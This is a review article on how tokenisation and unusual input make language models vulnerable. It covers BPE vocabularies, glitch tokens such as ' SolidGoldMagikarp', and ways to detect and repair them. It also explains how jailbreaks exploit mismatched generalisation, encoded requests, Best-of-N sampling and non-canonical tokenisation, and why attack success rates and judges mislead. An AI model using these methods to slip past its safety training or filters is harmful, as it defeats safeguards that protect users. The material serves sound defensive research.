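# How Unusual Input and Tokenisation Make Language Models Vulnerable

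## How a model reads text, and what counts as unusual input

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on that list. The pieces, usually words or parts of words, are called tokens, and the list is called the vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) examined models with vocabularies from 32,000 entries (Meta's Llama 2) to 256,000 (Google's Gemma). The model also outputs token numbers, which the tokeniser turns back into text.

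The model uses each token's number to look up one row of a large table. This row, called the token's embedding, is a long list of numbers and is all the model receives about that token. It contains information about the token's spelling only to the extent that training has put it there. In a model with separate tables for input and output, a training step adds information to an input row only if the text in that step contains the row's token. Land and Bartolo explain that the rows of tokens absent from the training text stay near their small starting values or shrink towards zero.

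Training text contains few of the possible spellings, characters and layouts, and only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences. Input outside this range is sometimes harmless, but it can also cause a model to make mistakes or answer requests it would normally refuse, and it can get past filters that should have stopped it.

### Building a vocabulary by merging

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build the vocabulary. It began in 1994 as a compression method that replaced the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with a single unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. BPE let these systems spell any new word out of familiar parts.

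Their paper includes a toy dictionary of four words with counts: "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2, "newest" 6 and "widest" 3. The procedure starts by splitting every word into letters and adding an end-of-word mark, written here as a dot. It then counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. "e" stands before "s" in "newest" and "widest", so that pair occurs 6 + 3 = 9 times. Two other pairs tie with it, and the program takes whichever it met first. The first five merges are these:

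| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

A real tokeniser goes on for tens of thousands of merges and stops at a size that its developers chose in advance.

To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "lowest", which is not in the dictionary, starts as seven symbols, l o w e s t ·, and the five merges reduce it to two tokens, "low" and "est·". The word "lower" is in the dictionary, but it was too rare for the tokeniser to learn a merge specific to it, so it becomes four tokens: "low", "e", "r" and the dot. The typo "lowets" becomes five. Splitting a word into more and smaller tokens than usual is called fragmentation.

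Merging can also leave unused entries in the vocabulary. After the third merge, "es" and "est" remain in the vocabulary, but neither appears in the encoded dictionary because every occurrence has been merged into "est·". Sennrich and colleagues noted in a footnote that this could happen, and gave the example of "safeguar", which might always be merged into "safeguard". They found no such cases in their tests. Nine years later, Land and Bartolo found many among glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make a model behave wrongly when they appear in its input.

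Tokenisers for current models usually start from bytes instead of letters and never merge across a space. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that the same word between the same spaces therefore always yields the same tokens. A model's training data then contains each common word millions of times, split the same way each time.

### One text, many token sequences

The vocabulary nearly always allows a text to be split into tokens in more than one way. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. Let *x* be a text and *V* a vocabulary. A tokenisation of *x* is any sequence of entries from *V* that gives exactly *x* when joined end to end. The tokeniser is a function τ from texts to token sequences, and decoding is a function κ from token sequences back to texts, with κ(τ(*x*)) = *x* for every text.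 The sequence τ(*x*) is the canonical tokenisation of *x*, and every other tokenisation of *x* is non-canonical. Although encoding a text and then decoding it always returns the same text, decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may give a different sequence from the original.

Their example is the word "revolution", with a vocabulary of the 26 single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenisation is the single token "revolution". The other tokenisations split the word into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", where "re", "ol" and "ution" can each be either one token or separate letters. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tokenisations, or 9 including the canonical one.

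For longer texts it is easier to count from left to right. Let *N*(*i*) be the number of ways to tokenise the first *i* characters. Then

*N*(0) = 1, and *N*(*i*) = the sum of *N*(*i* − |*t*|) over all tokens *t* that match the text ending at position *i*,

where |*t*| is the length of the token. Each term in the sum stands for one choice of last token. For "revolution" the values from *N*(0) to *N*(10) are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 9. The jump at the end comes from three possible last tokens: "n" contributes *N*(9) = 4, "ution" contributes *N*(5) = 4, and "revolution" contributes *N*(0) = 1.

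The number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text because independent choices multiply. If a text contains *k* separate stretches that can each be cut in at least two ways, it has at least 2 to the power *k* tokenisations, and *k* grows roughly in proportion to length. Real vocabularies offer more choices than the toy one because BPE keeps the intermediate product of every merge. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenisations of the word "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary. (Six letters can be cut in only 32 ways, so the count presumably includes the space before the word.) The abstract of their paper has more than 10 to the power 267 tokenisations. This number is easy to compute, but nobody can try all the sequences.

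A person typing into a chat window cannot send any of these alternatives, because the tokeniser converts whatever they type into its canonical token sequence. Sending a non-canonical sequence requires control over tokenisation, which anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine has.

### Where the parts of a system disagree

Developers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model, and on a smaller body of text. If the two bodies of text differ, the vocabulary contains entries that hardly ever appear in the model's training data. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B used the same dataset for the tokeniser and the model. Land and Bartolo took the 993 vocabulary entries whose embeddings looked least trained, prompted the model to repeat each one, and found 10 to which it gave a probability below 1%. OLMo v1.7 7B uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and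 there the same test found 178. The two models differ in other ways too, so the difference in training data may not explain the whole gap.

A further mismatch arises between the stages of the model's training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across vast and varied text, and in doing so picks up languages, file formats and codes. Post-training is much smaller. It teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, typically by rewarding the answers that human or automated raters prefer. Many developers then add guard classifiers, which are separate models that check the main model's input or output.

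Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two failure modes to explain why refusals learned this way break down. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, for instance by presenting a harmful request as research. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model understands an input well enough to act on it but has never learned to refuse it, because pre-training covers far more kinds of input than safety training does. Mismatched generalisation is the natural hypothesis to test on strange tokens, spellings and layouts because it requires unusual input, whereas competing objectives can undo a refusal in ordinary English.

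Wei and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2023 on 32 harmful requests. When asked plainly, the models refused most of them; GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% and Claude v1.3 to none. With an attack built on a standard text encoding, the shares rose to 34% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, and in 91% of cases its outcome was unclear, mostly because it could not make sense of the encoded text. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, since a model has to be able to read an input before it can comply with it. But when the attack only encoded the request, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to just 9% and Claude to none, so the strangeness of the input explains only part of the effect.

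Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the same study failed. Yet at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Safety training seems to have given the model little protection against kinds of attack that the training didn't include.

Wei and colleagues could not see the models' training data, and they described their confirmation as indirect. The idea is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent explanation and adds that the specific reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aims to test mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually. A successful combined attack fits the theory, but it changes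 several things at once and so cannot show which of them the safety training had missed. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) applies the same reasoning to token boundaries. It argues that pre-training is large enough for a model's understanding of a text to generalise to non-canonical tokenisations, but post-training may be too small for refusal to generalise to them as well.

Mismatched generalisation does not explain every failure on unusual input. If the model cannot process a token at all, its abilities have failed along with its safety training, and the more likely cause is a mismatch between the tokeniser's vocabulary and the pre-training data. The weakness may also lie outside the model. Wei and colleagues noted that a filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode, even when the model can decode it. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as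 the model they protect.

### Kinds of unusual input

Input can be unusual at any level, from a single token to the layout of the whole page. Much unusual input looks normal on a screen.

| What is unusual | What it consists of | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Vocabulary entries that the training text seldom or never contained | Text, sometimes an odd name or scrap of code |
| Token boundaries | The same characters, cut in non-canonical places | No difference |
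| Changed characters | Misspellings, swapped letters, added spaces or punctuation | Damaged but readable text |
| Hidden characters | Characters with no visible shape, or look-alikes from another alphabet | Little or no difference |
| Structural markers | Special tokens or imitations of them, where only the user's own text should be | Stray markup |
| Encodings and layouts | Ciphers, pictures made of characters, unfamiliar formats | Code, a picture or a strange arrangement |
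| Repetition | One token many times in a row | The same word over and over |

The structural markers belong to the chat template, the fixed format that separates the user's words from the developer's instructions and the model's replies. The kinds of unusual input also overlap. Changing a character usually also moves the token boundaries around it, as in the "lowets" example, so researchers cannot tell which change did the harm from an experiment that alters only the spelling.

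### Accident, chance and search

The same odd input can reach a model in different ways, and the meaning of a failure rate depends on how the input arrived. Some failures are accidents, as when a user mistypes or a program passes along a web page that happens to contain a glitch token. Land and Bartolo expected such accidents to matter more as models come to retrieve and process outside data by themselves. For accidental failures, the useful number is how often the input occurs in normal use, which few studies measure.

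Experimenters who use random perturbations alter the input by chance, without regard to how the model will respond, and average the results. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, using randomly chosen non-canonical tokenisations of the text. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. These are averages over typical strange inputs, so a model with a good average can still fail badly on a few sequences.

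Adversarial search uses the model's responses or internal probabilities to look for the few inputs that do the most damage. Steger and colleagues define it formally as a search for the tokenisation that makes a wrong answer most probable relative to the right one. The search measures the maximum damage rather than the average that random perturbation measures, and the two can differ greatly because a single paragraph can have more than 10 to the power 267 possible tokenisations.

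Adversarial prompting means deliberately choosing input to make a model misbehave, which excludes misbehaviour triggered by accident. Searching for such input counts, even if each change is random, as long as someone selects among the results. For example, the Best-of-N attack tries many randomly altered versions of a harmful request and succeeds if any of them gets an answer. An attacker who already knows of a weak spot can reuse it without searching.

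### How studies score an attack

Studies of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, mostly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, either a person or a model, decides which answers count as harmful. Wei and colleagues read the answers and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without checking whether the on-topic answers were correct. Most later studies use another model to sort the answers, either a classifier built for the purpose or a general chat model given grading instructions.

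Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare success rates that do not measure the same thing. One reason is that attacks get different numbers of tries. In one published comparison, an attack with 392 sampled answers per request scored 89%, while its rival, with one answer per request, scored 31%. If a request has probability *p* of succeeding on one try, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable, and at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of them. By their own reading, many of those requests were not really harmful, which inflates the figure further. The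 success of an attack that uses many random variants can be credited to the variants only if the attack beats plain repetition of the original request.

The judge's errors are another reason. Suppose that the true success rate is α, that the judge recognises a share *TPR* of the harmful answers (its true-positive rate), and that it wrongly flags a share *FPR* of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The rate that a study can expect to report is then

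*TPR* × α + *FPR* × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second system, the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

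Errors of this size are common. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked automated judges against human majority votes on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but flagged too many harmless ones. Three chat-model judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, so the measured success rate would vary greatly with the choice of judge. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports a gap of about 30% between two newer judges on the same models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its judges agreed only moderately on individual answers.

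*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated judges. Its human labellers marked thousands of answers that five attacks had drawn from four open-weight models, and four widely used judges did little better than chance on these answers. The sample was hard because, to save labour, the study showed its labellers only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The ranking of attacks is more telling. Best-of-N tries thousands of random variants, and each one gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the study corrected for false alarms.

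Some checks give better results. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), a chat-model judge agreed with one human annotator on 82% of 288 answers and with another on 81%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 76%. Because people differ about what is harmful, no judge can match all of them.

Unusual input makes it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded, because it tends to produce unusual output. A model may write garbled text that contains alarming words but no usable content, and some judges score that as a success. It is therefore safest to compare success rates within one study, with the same requests and the same number of tries. Even then, it helps if someone has checked the judge separately on each attack.

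## Vocabulary entries the model barely learned

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), an entry in the vocabulary that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and reused for GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe coming across it while developing a method to find the input most likely to make a language model produce a chosen output. They had noticed that tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so they grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The same few odd strings came up in run after run, even though the token nearest the centre should have been related to the others in its cluster.

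Many of these tokens had embeddings, or lists of numbers, unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The two researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the shortest embeddings, meaning those closest to zero. Web searches explained little about the strings, so they tried ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute", and when they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it wrote "182".

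Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat each token in the vocabulary. It repeated most of them correctly. They gave a few thousand doubtful ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 that neither model had reproduced properly. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". These were mostly word fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". They classed the other 133 or so as "truly weird". ChatGPT stopped in mid-sentence or wrote an unrelated word, while GPT-3's replies included claims not to have heard, invented spellings and insults ("You're a jerk").

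Some of these tokens also produced different answers across runs at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token and so should give the same answer every time. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several answers were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* replied that OpenAI's models varied like this on ordinary prompts too, which makes the variation weak evidence that the tokens are special. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though GPT-3 still responded abnormally to the tokens.

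The name belongs to a Reddit user. *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) quotes Watkins's announcement that several of the strings were usernames from r/counting, a forum whose members had spent almost a decade counting towards five million, one number per post. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced others to the code behind an online shop, log files from the games Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

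### How a token misses its training

BPE adds a string to the vocabulary if it is frequent in the text used to build the tokeniser, even if the surrounding text is not useful for training the model. The most active members of the Reddit forum r/counting had each written tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. Commenters on Rumbelow and Watkins's post suggested that this made the usernames frequent enough to become tokens, and that OpenAI later filtered such comments out of the model's training text. The details are a guess, and another commenter found the same names in the code of a GitHub project that maintains the forum's leaderboard, which would also explain the tokens.

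Counts from public data support the idea that glitch tokens were rare in the training text. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* recorded how many of 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, contained each GPT-2 token. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens, and most of the rare tokens the author tested misbehaved. There were exceptions, so rarity does not always predict whether a token will misbehave.

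A string can become a token without being widespread, because BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. The tokeniser dataset for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, is public, so Land and Bartolo could look up where odd tokens came from. One document, written to show how long a Java variable name can be, repeated the same run of mock Latin so often that it produced several long tokens by itself. Several Swiss German tokens came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. Land and Bartolo suggest capping the count from any one document.

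A token with no training examples fails in two places. On the input side, its untrained embedding gives the model almost no information. On the output side, training works against it. Let *h* be the list of numbers that the model has computed just before choosing the next token, and let *w* be a token's row in the output table. The larger the product *w* · *h*, the higher the probability *p* that the model gives the token. In the simplest form of training, with a small step size η, each prediction changes the row as follows:

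*w* becomes *w* + η(1 − *p*)*h* if the token came next, and *w* − η*p**h* if it did not.

If a token is never the next token in the training text, training updates only subtract from its row. The row drifts away from the average *h* until the model gives the token a probability near zero in every context. To repeat a glitch token, the model therefore has to read an input entry it learned nothing about and then produce a token it learned never to write.

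GPT-2 uses a single table for input and output, so the subtractions also change its input embeddings. This probably explains what Rumbelow and Watkins saw, because rows that have all moved in the same direction end up close together, though they are not necessarily short.

Merging leaves behind another group of tokens that hardly occur, like "es" and "est" in the toy dictionary. Tokenisers usually number tokens in the order they create them, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* points out that many known glitch tokens have numbers just below those of longer tokens that contain them. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. The adjacent numbers suggest that " TheNitrome" rarely occurred without "Fan" after it, so the two merged almost at once. The post gives a count of 0 for both tokens and 8 for the shorter "Nitrome".

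The same process can produce tokens that contain only part of a character. Computers store most text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. A tokeniser that merges bytes may build a Chinese character in several steps and keep each intermediate result as a token. Such an incomplete token forms valid text only when adjacent tokens supply the missing bytes. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang et al., 2025) examines the weaknesses that these tokens cause in unlikely pairs. Many vocabularies also include tokens for the 13 of 256 possible byte values that never appear in valid UTF-8.

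Finally, a configuration error can make a token unreachable, so that the tokeniser never produces it from any text. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 such emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models, all clearly untrained. These tokens waste space in the vocabulary, but users cannot trigger them by typing. Typing the string is enough to trigger most other under-trained tokens, so an attacker needs no special access to the model, and a user can trigger one by accident.

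### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Asking a model to repeat every token takes a long time, so Land and Bartolo first rank the vocabulary by an indicator they compute from the embedding tables. They use one of two indicators, depending on the model's design.

If the model has separate input and output tables, the indicator is the length of the token's input row, since the rows of unused tokens stay short or shrink. If it has one shared table, they start from a few tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders reserved for later. Let *u* be the average of those rows. For a token with row *E*, the indicator is the cosine distance

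*C* = 1 − (*E* · *u*) / (|*E*| |*u*|).

This value is 0 if the two rows point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Training pushes all unused rows in a similar direction, so a value near 0 suggests that the model may have barely learned the entry.

Land and Bartolo then run their repetition test, with its 1% threshold, on the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. Each prompt repeats a token so that, if the token is normal, the model is very likely to produce it next. Land and Bartolo leave out incomplete and unreachable tokens, for which they could not construct such prompts automatically.

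They checked the shortcut on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The indicators tracked how often each token occurred in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed. The top 2% included 175 of these, so the cut-off missed 16.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
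|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser but learned from different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. The test confirms " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, which also uses the tokeniser, but not in GPT-2 itself. A large vocabulary adds to the risk, but Command R+ has a low figure despite its large vocabulary. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet their counts differ by a factor of four, so the count depends on the model as well as on its tokeniser. The figure for Qwen1.5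 is probably too low, because more than four fifths of its tested tokens failed and others beyond the 2% cutoff would likely fail too.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) presents GlitchHunter, another method for finding glitch tokens, which uses the clustering that Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed. It links tokens with similar embeddings, picks out suspicious clusters and queries the model about the tokens in them. This took 73% fewer queries than testing every token. Across eight models its precision reached 99.44%, meaning that nearly everything it flagged was a real glitch token, but it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens on average. *GlitchProber* (2024) starts with a small sample of tokens that people have labelled and compares the model's internal activity on other tokens with its activity on the sample. GlitchMiner, which Wu and colleagues published in 2026, chooses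 which tokens to test using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output.

All of these need the model's weights or internal activity. For closed models, outsiders have to guess likely tokens and ask the model to repeat them. OpenAI publishes its tokenisers, and Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens that had failed in open-weight models with the same vocabulary. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary with new glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Certain fragments confused Anthropic's Claude 2.1 but not Claude 3, which has a different tokeniser. The programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 misread that string as "jndl" or "JDL". It is probably part of the name of a user with 163,477 posts on the old counting forum.

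### Testing the whole vocabulary

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, report far more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo did. They tested every entry in the vocabularies of ten open-weight models by asking each model to repeat the string exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. If the model fails any of these tasks, the entry counts as a glitch token. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens (17.17% of its vocabulary) and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 (11.86%). The tasks come from GlitchQuiz, a test that largely the same team introduced in an earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

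Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, which preceded Llama-3.1-8B and has the same vocabulary size. Tang and colleagues also give counts for looser and stricter definitions, so readers can see where the forty-fold difference comes from.

| What counts as a failure | Model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on repetition, among the top 2% of suspects | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
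| Inexact repetition | Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| Inexact repetition or wrong spelling | Llama-3.1-8B | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| Inexact repetition, wrong spelling or wrong length | Llama-3.1-8B | 22,026 | 17.17% |

Almost half of the 22,026 tokens pass the repetition test and fail only on spelling or length. These failures don't necessarily mean that a token is under-trained. A model can interpret and use a word correctly but still miscount its letters, because the token's embedding may contain little information about its spelling.

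Tang and colleagues answer that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, which suggests that the failures depend on the token and not just on a general weakness at counting. However, a token can be hard to count because it is long or contains unusual characters, even if the model has seen it often. The model's ability also matters. Llama-3.1-70B fails on 15,878 tokens, over 6,000 fewer than the 8B version, which has the same vocabulary.

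Repetition tests alone still give a count twenty times Land and Bartolo's. Their procedure tested at most 2,540 tokens in Llama 3 8B, so it could not have found more. It also used a far stricter criterion. A model that turns "ignty" into "sovereignty" fails an exact repetition test, although it may give the right token a probability well above 1%. Rumbelow and Watkins would have called such a token merely confused. The larger counts are best read as the number of tokens a model handles unreliably in isolation, and the smaller ones as a conservative count of tokens it barely learned.

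Such tokens can cause trouble for users even in ordinary text. Tang and colleagues open with the example of "fortawesome", the name of the maker of an icon library. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space in the middle, the same model described the icons. This kind of compressed name is common in code. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, 1.9% of the test questions contained a glitch token. The share was 7.6% in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

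Most of these did little harm. The repair described below applied to 489 of the affected questions and changed the result on only seven, improving five and worsening two. Tang and colleagues then wrote three tasks in which the answer depended on the token: answering a question about a named thing, copying a sentence and completing a piece of code. The five models they tested failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of glitch tokens. A glitch token thus seldom matters in the background of a long question, but often does when it is in the name the question is about.

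### Repairing a trained model

Glitch tokens are easiest to deal with before the main training run, because a trained model's vocabulary is difficult to change. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokeniser on text that resembles the training data, processing both the same way, and looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

One way to try to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge that creates it, so that the tokeniser stops one step earlier and passes on the two pieces. Tang and colleagues did this for all glitch tokens at once. It fixed 36.82% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.73% and 6.48% of the tokens that had worked. Because most tokens had worked, the deletion broke more than it repaired. In Llama it repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, which raised the share of glitch tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen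 the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

Deleting the merge that forms a glitch token can also break normal tokens that are built from it. Qwen's tokeniser, for example, builds the ordinary word "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", which is a glitch token. Without the merge for "rastructure", the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model handles badly. Deleting further merges to break glitch tokens into smaller pieces broke even more normal tokens and did not reliably fix more glitch tokens.

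GlitchPatch leaves the tokeniser unchanged and uses a small program to find known glitch tokens in its canonical output, replacing each one with normal tokens that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" remains a single token, because the program replaces "rastructure" only where it appears as a separate token. The method relies on models being able to read many non-canonical tokenisations.

The work lies in choosing the replacement for each token in advance. Every way of spelling the string with normal tokens is a candidate, including ways that the merge history would never produce. A quick score, based on how often the pieces and adjacent pairs of pieces fail simple tests, narrows the list to eight. Each of the eight must pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. The program then puts *m* = 12 further questions to the model, with the original token and with the replacement,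 and computes

*U* = *N*(fixed) / *m* − κ × *N*(broken) / *m*₊ − λ × Δ / *B*.

Here *N*(fixed) is the number of wrong answers that the replacement corrects, and *N*(broken) is the number of correct answers that it makes wrong. The model answered *m*₊ questions correctly with the original token. The replacement adds Δ tokens, and the method allows at most *B* = 8. The weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02. The program adopts the replacement with the highest *U* if that score exceeds 0.05 and the replacement then passes four new questions.

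Suppose the model gets 3 of the 12 questions right with the original token, and a replacement with two extra tokens corrects 8 of the other 9. If the model still gets the first three right, *U* = 8/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 2/8 ≈ 0.66, and the program accepts the replacement for the final check. If the model now gets one of those three wrong, *U* = 8/12 − 2 × 1/3 − 0.005 = −0.005, and the program rejects the replacement.

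Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. Choosing a replacement for each token individually was important, because splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them in three of the models. GlitchPatch cannot fix some tokens, such as the 5% of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B that were single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens could replace.

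Three earlier repairs work inside the model. GlitchProber corrects the activity of selected neurons each time the model runs. GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of normal tokens near it. GlitchCleaner trains a small addition to the network that switches on only for the affected tokens. Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same models:

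| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, ten models | Preparation per model | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Neuron activity | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | An added component | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Token sequence | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

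GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it is designed never to replace them. This is only a small advantage, since even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in two thousand of the roughly 1.6 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies. In practice, GlitchPatch is useful because a company can add it to a model it has already tested, and remove it again, without changing the weights. But the company has to recompute the replacements after any change to the model or its tokeniser.

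The fix rate somewhat overstates how well GlitchPatch works, because GlitchPatch chooses replacements by how well they do on repetition, spelling and length, and the fix rate measures the same three abilities with different wording. On the tasks about names, copying and code, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. In passages containing a glitch token, it also made the model 3.8% better at predicting the words that followed the token, a measurement that does not depend on those three abilities.

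### The newest models

Tang and colleagues state that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they did not test any of these models, and the sources they cite are informal. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about endless repetition. This is weak evidence of a badly trained vocabulary entry, because a model can fall into a loop for many reasons. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, they cite individuals' posts on the discussion site LessWrong, and the post cited for GPT-5 is an analysis of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

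The claim is still plausible. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, and Tang and colleagues found unreliable ones in open-weight models from 2026, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Nobody has published a count for the leading closed models. The Claude 2 fragments failed on Claude 3, which shows that a weak spot can disappear when a developer changes the tokeniser.

### Do glitch tokens make output unsafe?

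Land and Bartolo suggested that glitch tokens might be used to bypass safeguards, but they did not test this. GPT-3's insults in 2023 were responses to harmless requests and did not give anyone dangerous help.

The best evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. A chat model rated an average of 23.4% of the answers unsafe, ranging from 17.3% for Llama-3.1-70B to 30.9% for Mistral-7B. With GlitchPatch, the average fell to 6.1%. This repair changed only the tokens and not the text of the requests, which suggests that the glitch tokens themselves caused some of the unsafe answers. GlitchEdit, which works in an entirely different way, lowered the rate to 8.8%.

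Tang and colleagues do not report how often the models gave unsafe answers to the same requests without a glitch token. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much a glitch token raises the risk, or whether any irrelevant word would have a similar effect. The fix rates also do not closely match the safety results. GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit but left 15.6% of answers unsafe.

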